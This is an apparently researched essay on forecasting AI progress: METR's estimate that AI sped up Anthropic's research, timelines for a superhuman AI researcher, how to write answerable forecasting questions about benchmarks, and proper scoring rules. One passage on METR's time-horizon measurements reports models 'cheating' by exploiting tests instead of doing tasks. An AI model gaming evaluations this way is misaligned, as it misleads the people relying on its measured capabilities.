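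METR's range also leaves next year's progress very uncertain. If the historical pace is 15 ECI points a year, then 1.3, two or three times that pace would add about 20, 30 or 45 points. By the rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles every five points, it would grow about 15-fold, 64-fold or 512-fold. A moderate disagreement about pace therefore becomes a huge one about time horizons, though the largest figure is mainly an illustration of this, because nobody has tested the rule on models so far beyond today's.

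Feedback could change the pace again during the year. If the pace stayed at twice the historical rate, twelve months would bring two years of historical progress. The year would bring 2.9 years of progress if the pace doubled again smoothly, and 1.4 if it fell steadily back to the historical rate. That range is about as wide as METR's plausible range for today's pace, which is 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The current pace therefore matters about as much to a one-year forecast as whether acceleration compounds, although compounding matters far more over several years.

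### Does a doubled pace mean that acceleration will continue?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Write c for the growth rate of compute and a for that of efficiency. Overall progress then grows at a + c. To double it while c stays the same, algorithmic efficiency must improve faster by a factor of

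(2(a + c) − c) / a = 2 + c/a

If compute normally contributes between half as much as algorithms and just as much, that factor is 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra compute for experiments, improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. She then accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which means that staying at the faster pace takes more and more labour. Her final estimate is about 10 times as much labour, equivalent to each researcher working 10 times as fast.

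If AI really multiplies researchers' output tenfold, and the next model multiplies it further, progress could accelerate very quickly. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, within a year. But the last step of her calculation also implies that constant help from AI would not sustain even the present pace, because diminishing returns would slow progress again. Progress will keep accelerating only if better models increase researchers' output faster than the remaining problems get harder. METR has not seen strong diminishing returns so far.

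Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

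More careful surveys give smaller numbers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and their speed by 3 times. Their estimates for particular dates were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expressed similar doubts about Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the jump in spring 2026. Anthropic's researchers said that it made them about four times as productive, but Todd thought AI had probably not helped enough to explain the jump.

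### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of the group's scenario *AI 2027*. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same factor (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

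Their own model had given this a very low probability. Less than three months earlier, they had published its distributions under each forecaster's assumptions. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

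All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human research team and no AI. Kokotajlo previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

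They reached these forecasts by comparing several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing promising research | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
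| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the feedback | Sometime in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported help from AI | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates fall within a year and a half of each other, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's internal data. If those overstate the speed-up, most of the dates are too early. But some of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates lean late if that acceleration happens.

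The February date deserves particular caution. To get it, the authors discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up, which left only a small and extreme fraction of the simulations. If the model was missing something important, the remaining simulations may match November 2026 for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

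To raise the claim's probability from 4% to 50%, METR's evidence must be 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. It is hard to say whether a mostly redacted assessment, by a team that partly disagreed, meets that standard. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because anyone who doubts the model that produced the 4% would already think that figure too low. Anthropic's earlier reports had also pointed towards a large speed-up.

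Other forecasts for 2027 depend on milestones with different definitions. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends Anthropic's data on automation and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. Mowshowitz puts the probability of full automation in 2027 a little below 50%. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. A forecaster could expect AI to lead research in 2027 without expecting it to automate research fully or replace the best human team.

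### Evidence for a slower pace

The strongest objections come from data on everyday work. Ramez Naam calculates an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for AI agents inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for those inside Google. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he finds that time horizons converted from ECI benchmark scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. Some gap was to be expected, because METR uses newcomers' times for its benchmark tasks, and an expert can do many of them much faster. Naam estimates that this effect is up to tenfold, which leaves a good part of the gap unexplained.

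The gap affects next year's forecast differently depending on whether it is growing. If it stays at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work will improve at the same rate as the benchmarks and, at one doubling every four months, reach each level about 20 months later. If the gap keeps widening, real work will improve more slowly than the benchmarks, and extending a benchmark trend will overestimate progress by more each year. Naam finds that the gap is widening, based on how slowly OpenAI's figure grew after June.

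That evidence covers only a few months at one company. Researchers may also give agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the gain. An agent that often fails to finish a long task alone can still save a researcher a lot of time. METR heard that AI mostly assists Anthropic's staff, so short autonomous horizons at OpenAI are compatible with faster research at Anthropic, but they are much harder to reconcile with AI replacing all researchers within a year.

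Naam also objects to Anthropic's secrecy. OpenAI has published monthly success rates by task length, and Google has published a similar chart for one period, but Anthropic has released nothing as detailed.

The estimate for Anthropic also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The figure of 1.4 fits Naam's view that Anthropic was partly catching up. It is also more relevant to most public forecasting questions, which ask about the best model from any company.

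The public ECI scores show a similar pattern. The top score rose about 19 points in ten months, from 154 in January to 173.4 in November. At the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, it would have risen about 13, so progress was about one and a half times as fast. Even this estimate may be too high, because the period starts some time after one record and ends just after another.

METR says its estimate could be too high because the index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and causes other than AI may matter more than METR thinks. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, automation is still spreading, and the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

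For the best public model, these results suggest that progress will most likely run at around one and a half times the 2024 and 2025 rate, with a substantial chance that it returns to that rate and another that it runs at twice that rate. Forecasters can also state this as a mixture of the three rates. Forecasts of Anthropic's internal models need more weight on the doubled rate.

### Pauses and unreleased models

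All these estimates describe what happens if companies keep developing and releasing models much as before, but that could change. On 12 September, in the middle of METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. The data behind these trends include no coordinated slowdown, so forecasters can't estimate how likely one is by fitting the trends more carefully.

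Slower training and slower releases would affect forecasts differently. METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models, which had finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. A company with models like these in reserve could stop training and still set public records for months. A company that kept training but released nothing would look stagnant from outside while its researchers worked with better and better models. The best existing model could then be much better than the best public one, and outsiders could check only forecasts about the public one.

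A short pause might not be visible in ECI scores. At 14 points a year, three months without progress would leave the score 3.5 points lower than expected, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for the end of December is ten points wide. If only one company paused, the effect on the top score would probably be smaller, since several companies have been taking turns in the lead. A three-month pause would matter more for the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the pause would reduce a year's growth from 8-fold to 4.8-fold.

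Forecasters often deal with slowdowns by setting them aside, as Lifland and colleagues do when they assume no substantial deliberate one. This lets them say what they think about the technology without also predicting politics. But it gives only one part of the probability that the milestone will arrive:

P(milestone) = P(milestone | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(milestone | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

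Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If they think a slowdown has a 25% chance, their overall probability is 47.5%. They can then truthfully say both that the milestone is likely in 2027 if nobody slows down and that it probably won't arrive that year.

The condition must also be clear enough to check. People could disagree about many cases between a two-week pause at one company, which is probably not a substantial slowdown, and a year-long international halt, which certainly is. If a substantial slowdown does occur, the conditional forecast cannot be tested.

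The chance of a slowdown also depends on the progress that people are trying to forecast. Signs of a superhuman AI researcher would give governments and companies a stronger reason to intervene, so a pause is more likely in the futures where progress would otherwise be fastest. Anthropic's safety policy already sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of overall progress, compared with the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In the filing for its public share offering, the company said it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, although their own forecast is conditional on no such slowdown.

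## How can a question about AI stay answerable for a whole year?

A forecasting question about AI can become unanswerable even if nobody slows development. The best models may become too capable for the test it relies on, or the people who run the test may correct it, replace it or drop it. Other questions have two defensible answers because their writers left a detail open. A few extra sentences in the question would prevent most of these failures, but writers have to add them before the forecasts come in, because any rule chosen afterwards helps some forecasters and hurts others.

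### When the scale runs out

METR estimates a model's time horizon by testing it on tasks it can do and on harder tasks it can't. As Lee points out, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on the estimate. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. METR had often estimated the human times for such tasks instead of measuring them.

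With so few hard tasks, choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to 12 hours after the correction. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, the question *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* allows a threshold to resolve as soon as a model passes it. If someone had resolved "more than 14 hours" as a yes in February, the corrected estimate would no longer have supported that answer. Twelve of the question's 18 thresholds are above 16 hours, where METR calls its measurements unreliable, and five of them are only an hour apart.

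METR must also decide how to treat cheating, where a model passes by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR looks for such runs with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

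Longer tasks would extend the scale, but it is unclear what a horizon of several months would mean. In its January list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) notes that all its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length require collaboration. Different reasonable choices of long tasks could therefore produce quite different trends. Requiring a higher success rate doesn't avoid the problem. A 99% horizon would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, and if 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

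A question can allow for this by including an answer such as "above the measurable range". Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* has separate answers for 16 to 24 hours and for 24 hours or more, but METR cannot reliably distinguish the two with its tasks. A single top range of 16 hours or more would have matched what METR could measure, although someone who expects 20 hours and someone who expects 200 would then give the same answer.

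The question's writer must also decide what happens if there is no figure at all. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of around 60% that METR would have a time horizon to report for the end of 2026. Assuming it did, they put the chance of more than 16 hours at 68%. If a missing figure counts as a no, the probability of a yes is

0.60 × 0.68 = 41%

but if a missing figure makes the question void, a forecaster with the same beliefs should answer 68%.

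### Who runs the test, and under what conditions?

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. A question about whether any model will reach 90% this year could therefore be answered yes or no unless it specifies the harness. Either choice is reasonable, since the standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers and the other comes closer to showing what Astra can do with software designed for it.

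The source of a score can matter in the same way. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a forecasting survey for 2025 with the AI Futures Project. The survey's starting score for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 24%, achieved by OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI notes that this figure came from OpenAI, while the final score of 40.7% came from Epoch's own tests. Epoch had measured o3 at only 18.7%, so progress over the year was 17 percentage points using the survey's figures but 22 using only Epoch's.

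The survey also restricted how models could reach their scores. It counted only one attempt per problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). This ruled out o3's score of 71.7%, which was based on the best of five attempts. A programmer fixing real software normally has no access to hidden tests that show which of five solutions works.

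Under another of its rules, a model may not use more computing power than the wages of people doing the same work would buy. To set the budget in the 2026 survey, the judge ranks the tasks by what it would cost to pay people to solve them. If the model solves 60% of them, the budget is the total cost of the cheapest 60%, plus the highest cost in that group for each task the model didn't solve. Suppose ten tasks would cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and the model solves six. The six cheapest cost $210 and the four unsolved ones add $60 each, so the model may spend $450. This rule stops a developer from setting a record by spending far more on computing power, but it requires cost data that developers often don't publish. In the 2025 survey, the writers had to guess whether o3's score on FrontierMath met the limit.

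Who grades the work matters too. According to a METR finding cited in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied time horizon on SWE-bench Verified was about 50 minutes when automatic tests judged its solutions, but about 8 minutes when the software's maintainers did. Human graders will matter more as tests become more open-ended. METR's November update includes a task in which models design new evaluations and METR staff score them. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful.

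Finally, a deadline can apply to a model's release or to its measurement. One Manifold question sets a deadline for each, taking the highest score published by 30 April 2026 for any model released by February. The August question also allows two months for measurement. This extra time helps when a measurement is late, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. But METR doesn't promise to evaluate every important model, so the best one may never be measured. In August, its page still lacked figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

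### When the test changes

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath that corrected errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, so a score of 80% now takes 35 correct answers instead of 40. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes an 80% threshold on this tier but doesn't specify the version. The omission didn't matter, because Astra scored about 98% on the new one. Another entry on the same list, a METR time horizon above 20 hours, doesn't specify whether the 50% or the 80% horizon counts. In February, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour.

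Some benchmarks stop being useful before anyone replaces them. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI had earlier cited error rates of 5% to 10%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. Scores could therefore be too low because of faulty tests or too high because of memorization.

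The 2025 survey shows why a question should specify the benchmark's version. Its writers expected Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity tasks, to change, so they specified the tasks as published in August 2024. They did not specify a version for OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use. An update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of its tasks depend on live web pages, so scores from the start and end of the year are hard to compare. Epoch AI also raised the survey's final OSWorld value from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing the results.

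Four of the survey's questions depended on how OpenAI would rate its models' dangers under its safety framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025. Two, on cybersecurity and on the ability to act autonomously, had already resolved as yes under the old framework. The persuasion question became void because the new framework no longer tracked that risk. The new framework also tracked chemical and biological risks differently, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected that question to become void too. However, Epoch's final table lists the answer as yes. The median forecast had been 30%, so most forecasters were wrong on a question that would otherwise not have counted. A rule written in advance for replacement frameworks would have settled the question without a judgment call.

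### When the starting value is out of date

The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 and gave $4.7 billion as the starting value. Most of that was OpenAI's $3.6 billion, a figure from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion.

Someone who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14 billion from the stale value and $19 billion from the newer value of $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the stale value. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given almost $22 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Measured as a ratio, the stale value could account for about half the error, and underestimated growth for the rest. Some forecasters may have noticed the August date and allowed for it, in which case the stale value explains less of the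 error.

The Cybench question had a similar problem. The survey gave the best score as 35% because the writers didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. A starting value should therefore come with its date and source, and forecasters should know whether the writers will correct it if a newer one turns up.

Even a correct starting value can change while people are still answering. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. o3's FrontierMath score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. The organisers handled this well by recording when people answered and ranking the 138 early forecasters separately from the 275 later ones. A shorter window would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it, because a major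 release can come in any week.

### When people answer a different question

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave its panel of AI experts three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. FRI then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the figure was a forecast of the share of panellists who would choose it.

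Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share of the votes is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

but the single most likely share is 10%. Depending on how she reads the question, she could answer 10%, 20% or 26% without changing her mind about AI. And since the scenarios compete to be the best match, the rapid one could win even if many of its details never happened.

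Two outside readers pointed out the mistake, and FRI corrected its report in late 2025. FRI defends asking about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes. That is a good reason, but the answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will choose more or less at random. The question was also three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. FRI could have also asked for each expert's own probability and scored only the forecast of the votes.

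Shorter questions can also confuse people. Of the 33 explanations forecasters gave for their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to full-year revenue, and 22 were unclear about which measure they used. A worked example beside the question would help more than another paragraph of definitions.

### Rewriting a weak question

A list of predictions on Ren's blog gives an 85% chance that a frontier AI system will achieve over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. The benchmark and the date are clear, but little else is. A better version, written at the start of the year, could have asked:

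*What will be the highest score on SWE-bench Verified of any AI model released to the public by 31 August 2026?*

The rules below the question would settle the rest:

| Detail | Rule |
|---|---|
| Version | The 500 problems and their tests as of 1 January 2026 |
| Test | Epoch AI's own run with its standard harness, one attempt per problem, at most $10 per problem |
| Source and deadline | Scores on Epoch AI's website on 31 October 2026 |
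| Answers | Under 80%; 80% to under 85%; 85% to 90%; over 90%, with no finer ranges above that |
| Substitute | If Epoch AI has declared the benchmark unreliable by 31 August, the top ECI score, converted with Epoch's fitted curve from 1 January |
| Judge | A named person who has not published a forecast on the question |
| Void | Only if neither measure is available |

The cut-off date in the substitute rule would have affected which measure settled the question. Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed on 3 September, three days after the cut-off, so the original benchmark would still have applied. A cut-off of 31 October would have switched the question to the ECI. The rule also needs to specify whose opinion counts, because OpenAI had rejected the benchmark in February.

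The ECI is a reasonable substitute because it doesn't depend much on any one benchmark. METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which might suit questions about AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI is cheaper, and above it the person is. METR tried the measure on a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human work, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The horizon can keep rising as models improve without METR having to write longer tasks. But it isn't yet a good basis for a one-year question, because the human cost is very uncertain and apparent gains by two of the models turned out to be noise.

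### How the 2026 survey compares

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a survey, run with AI Digest, that closed on 25 January. The survey questions already include many of these rules. They name Eli Lifland as the judge, limit costs, exclude results that take the best of several automatically graded attempts, and allow for scores inflated by training on the test. Lifland also publishes his own AI forecasts. He was also the judge in 2025, when he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Anonymity removes some of the temptation to favour his own forecasts, but a judge with no forecast would be better.

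The rules are less precise about late measurements. If someone evaluates a 2026 model after the year ends, Lifland may include the result at his discretion. A fixed two-month buffer would be more predictable, although discretion helps if an important result arrives a day late.

The Manifold question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* reproduces the survey's rules for the ECI. If Epoch AI revises the index, the official year-end scores count, and if the meaning of the scores changes, Lifland can adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. These provisions cover the most likely problems. The rules on costs and attempts also apply to the ECI, but they are hard to enforce for an index based on 37 benchmarks. If a score on one benchmark broke the rules, Lifland would have to estimate what the index would have been without it.

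The time-horizon question asks for a doubling time rather than the highest horizon. According to an explanation posted under Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the calculation uses the models that set records in the twelve months up to the latest record. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons and divides ln 2 by the slope. One unusual measurement therefore affects the answer less than it would in a question about the year's maximum. But if METR had published nothing after Opus 4.6 in February, the answer would have been 3.7 months, based mostly on models from 2025.

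If METR changes its tasks, the survey uses the new suite as long as it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as hard as old ones of the same length. Even a modest change can shift the estimates. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold.

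Tasks that take people equally long can still differ in difficulty for AI, so the most direct way to compare an old task suite with a new one is to run the same models on both. Lifland will need such a comparison for METR's November update. The update's longer tasks could count as an extension of the old scale, but its more open-ended tasks may measure something different. If he decides that the new suite isn't a successor, he will have to calculate the 2026 doubling time from the old suite, which METR considers unreliable above 16 hours.

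## How should a one-year forecast be scored?

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Some rules reward people for giving forecasts they don't believe. Even among rules that reward honest forecasts, which forecaster scores best can depend on the unit of measurement.

### Yes-or-no questions

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Giving forecasters as many points as the probability they put on what happened is not a proper rule, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with a die. Someone who correctly believes that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six can expect 0.72 points by saying 17%, but 0.80 by saying 5% and even more by saying 0%.

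Weather forecasters ran into this problem long before AI forecasters did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring tempted them into "playing the system", and proposed a score that gives them no reason to. For a yes-or-no question, the usual modern version is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a yes, and o is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Lower is better. Brier himself added up the squared errors for both possible answers, so his scores are twice as large.

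Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but says p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared difference is zero only when p = q, so reporting the probability they believe gives the best expected score.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With a minus sign in front, it becomes a loss like the Brier score. The expected loss is

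−q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope, as p changes, is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The loss falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards, so this score is proper too.

The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
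| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, someone who gave it 2% instead of 10% loses an extra 0.15 on the Brier score but an extra 1.61 on the log score. If it doesn't happen, they do slightly better on both. Suppose one person gives 2% to each of 50 unlikely events, another gives 10% to each, and three of the 50 happen. Their Brier scores are equal, but the person who said 10% has the better log score.

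*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) explains the difference between the Brier and log scores in terms of the probability thresholds at which people would take a precaution against an event. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of one at 50%. The log score is therefore better for forecasts of rare, dangerous events, where the difference between 0.5% and 5% may determine whether a company adds a safeguard.

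Under the log score, one disputed answer can ruin a forecaster's whole record. If a judge resolves one question in fifty wrongly, even a nearly certain forecaster should not give the unlikely outcome much less than 2%. For a mixed set of AI questions with imperfect resolution rules, the Brier score is the safer main measure, and the log score is a useful check for overconfidence.

Using a proper scoring rule also matters when nobody is trying to influence the forecaster, for example when someone scores predictions from old interviews. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) makes this argument for weather forecasts, showing that only proper scores evaluate probabilities consistently. Under an improper rule, a person who gave exactly the right probabilities could expect to rank below someone who exaggerated them.

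### Three questions from 2025

In the AI Digest survey for 2025, three of the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings resolved, all as yes:

| Risk area | Median forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.4900 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.43 |
| Mean | | 0.2575 | 0.72 |
| Always saying 50% | | 0.2500 | 0.69 |

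On both scores, the median forecasts did slightly worse than always saying 50%. But this is almost no evidence about the forecasters' skill, because the result depends on one question. If the question with a 30% median forecast had resolved as no, the mean Brier score would have been 0.124, and if it had been voided, 0.141.

Even if 60%, 30% and 65% had been exactly the right probabilities, the expected mean score would have been 0.226, only 0.024 better than always saying 50%. The outcome of the 30% question alone changes the mean by 0.133, so luck could easily outweigh that advantage. All three questions also depended on one company's ratings, so they were not independent tests. Showing forecasting skill would take many more questions.

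### Quantities

For a forecast in percentiles, the standard proper score is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. If r is the forecaster's value for the percentile τ (written as a fraction, so 0.2 for the 20th) and x is the outcome, the loss is

τ(x − r) if x is above r

(1 − τ)(r − x) if x is below r

For a 20th-percentile forecast, the loss per unit of error is four times as large when the outcome falls below the forecast as when it falls above. Raising the forecast slightly therefore reduces the expected loss only while the forecaster thinks the outcome has less than a 20% chance of being lower. For a median forecast, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

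Cotra's revenue forecast for December 2026 had 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. Take a median of $110 billion between them, and suppose that revenue turns out to be $200 billion:

| Percentile | Forecast | Loss in billions of dollars | Loss in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | $60bn | 0.2 × 140 = 28 | 0.2 × ln(200/60) = 0.24 |
| 50th | $110bn | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 0.5 × ln(200/110) = 0.30 |
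| 80th | $300bn | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.2 × ln(300/200) = 0.08 |
| Mean | | 31 | 0.21 |

The loss in dollars measures the difference between forecast and outcome, and the loss in logarithms measures their ratio. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival's median was $300 billion and the outcome was $200 billion. The forecast of $110 billion scores better in dollars, because it is off by $90 billion and the rival's is off by $100 billion. The rival's scores better in logarithms, because it is 1.5 times the outcome, while the outcome is 1.8 times $110 billion.

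Gneiting and Raftery prove that a quantile loss stays proper, meaning that it rewards honest forecasts, on any scale that rises with the quantity. This covers both the original scale and a logarithmic one, since taking logarithms doesn't change which outcome is the median. Logarithms are better for revenue and time horizons, which grow by multiplication. On the original scale, questions about large quantities dominate the average score, and an error of a factor of two counts for more each year as the quantity grows.

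Percentage error isn't a proper score for a median forecast. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reports that businesses use it widely, presumably because sales, demand and costs can't be negative. Because the error is divided by the outcome, a forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. Suppose $60 billion, $110 billion and $300 billion are equally likely. The median is $110 billion, and forecasting it gives an expected percentage error of 49%. Forecasting $60 billion instead lowers the expected error to 42%.

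### Scoring the whole distribution

Some forecasters provide a complete distribution, F(y), which gives the probability that the outcome will be at most y. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if the threshold y is at or above the outcome x, and 0 otherwise. At each threshold, this is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most y?", and the integral adds up these scores across all thresholds. The result has the same unit as the quantity.

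A crude distribution with the revenue percentiles above gives each of the three values a probability of one third. With an outcome of $200 billion, the calculation has three parts:

- From $60 billion to $110 billion, F is 1/3 and should be 0, which adds 50 × 1/9 = 5.6.
- From $110 billion to $200 billion, F is 2/3 and should be 0, which adds 90 × 4/9 = 40.
- From $200 billion to $300 billion, F is 2/3 and should be 1, which adds 100 × 1/9 = 11.1.

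The total is $56.7 billion. A single-value forecast of $110 billion would have a CRPS of $90 billion, because the CRPS of a single value is its absolute error. Expressing uncertainty therefore improved the score by more than a third.

The CRPS is also twice the average quantile loss over every percentile from 0 to 100. The mean loss at the three percentiles is 31, and doubling it gives 62, fairly close to the CRPS of 56.7. But the three percentiles don't show how far the top of the distribution extends. Moving the top 20% of the probability from $300 billion to $1 trillion would leave all three quantile losses unchanged but add $28 billion to the CRPS. When forecasters have given only percentiles, it is better to score those than to invent the rest of the distribution.

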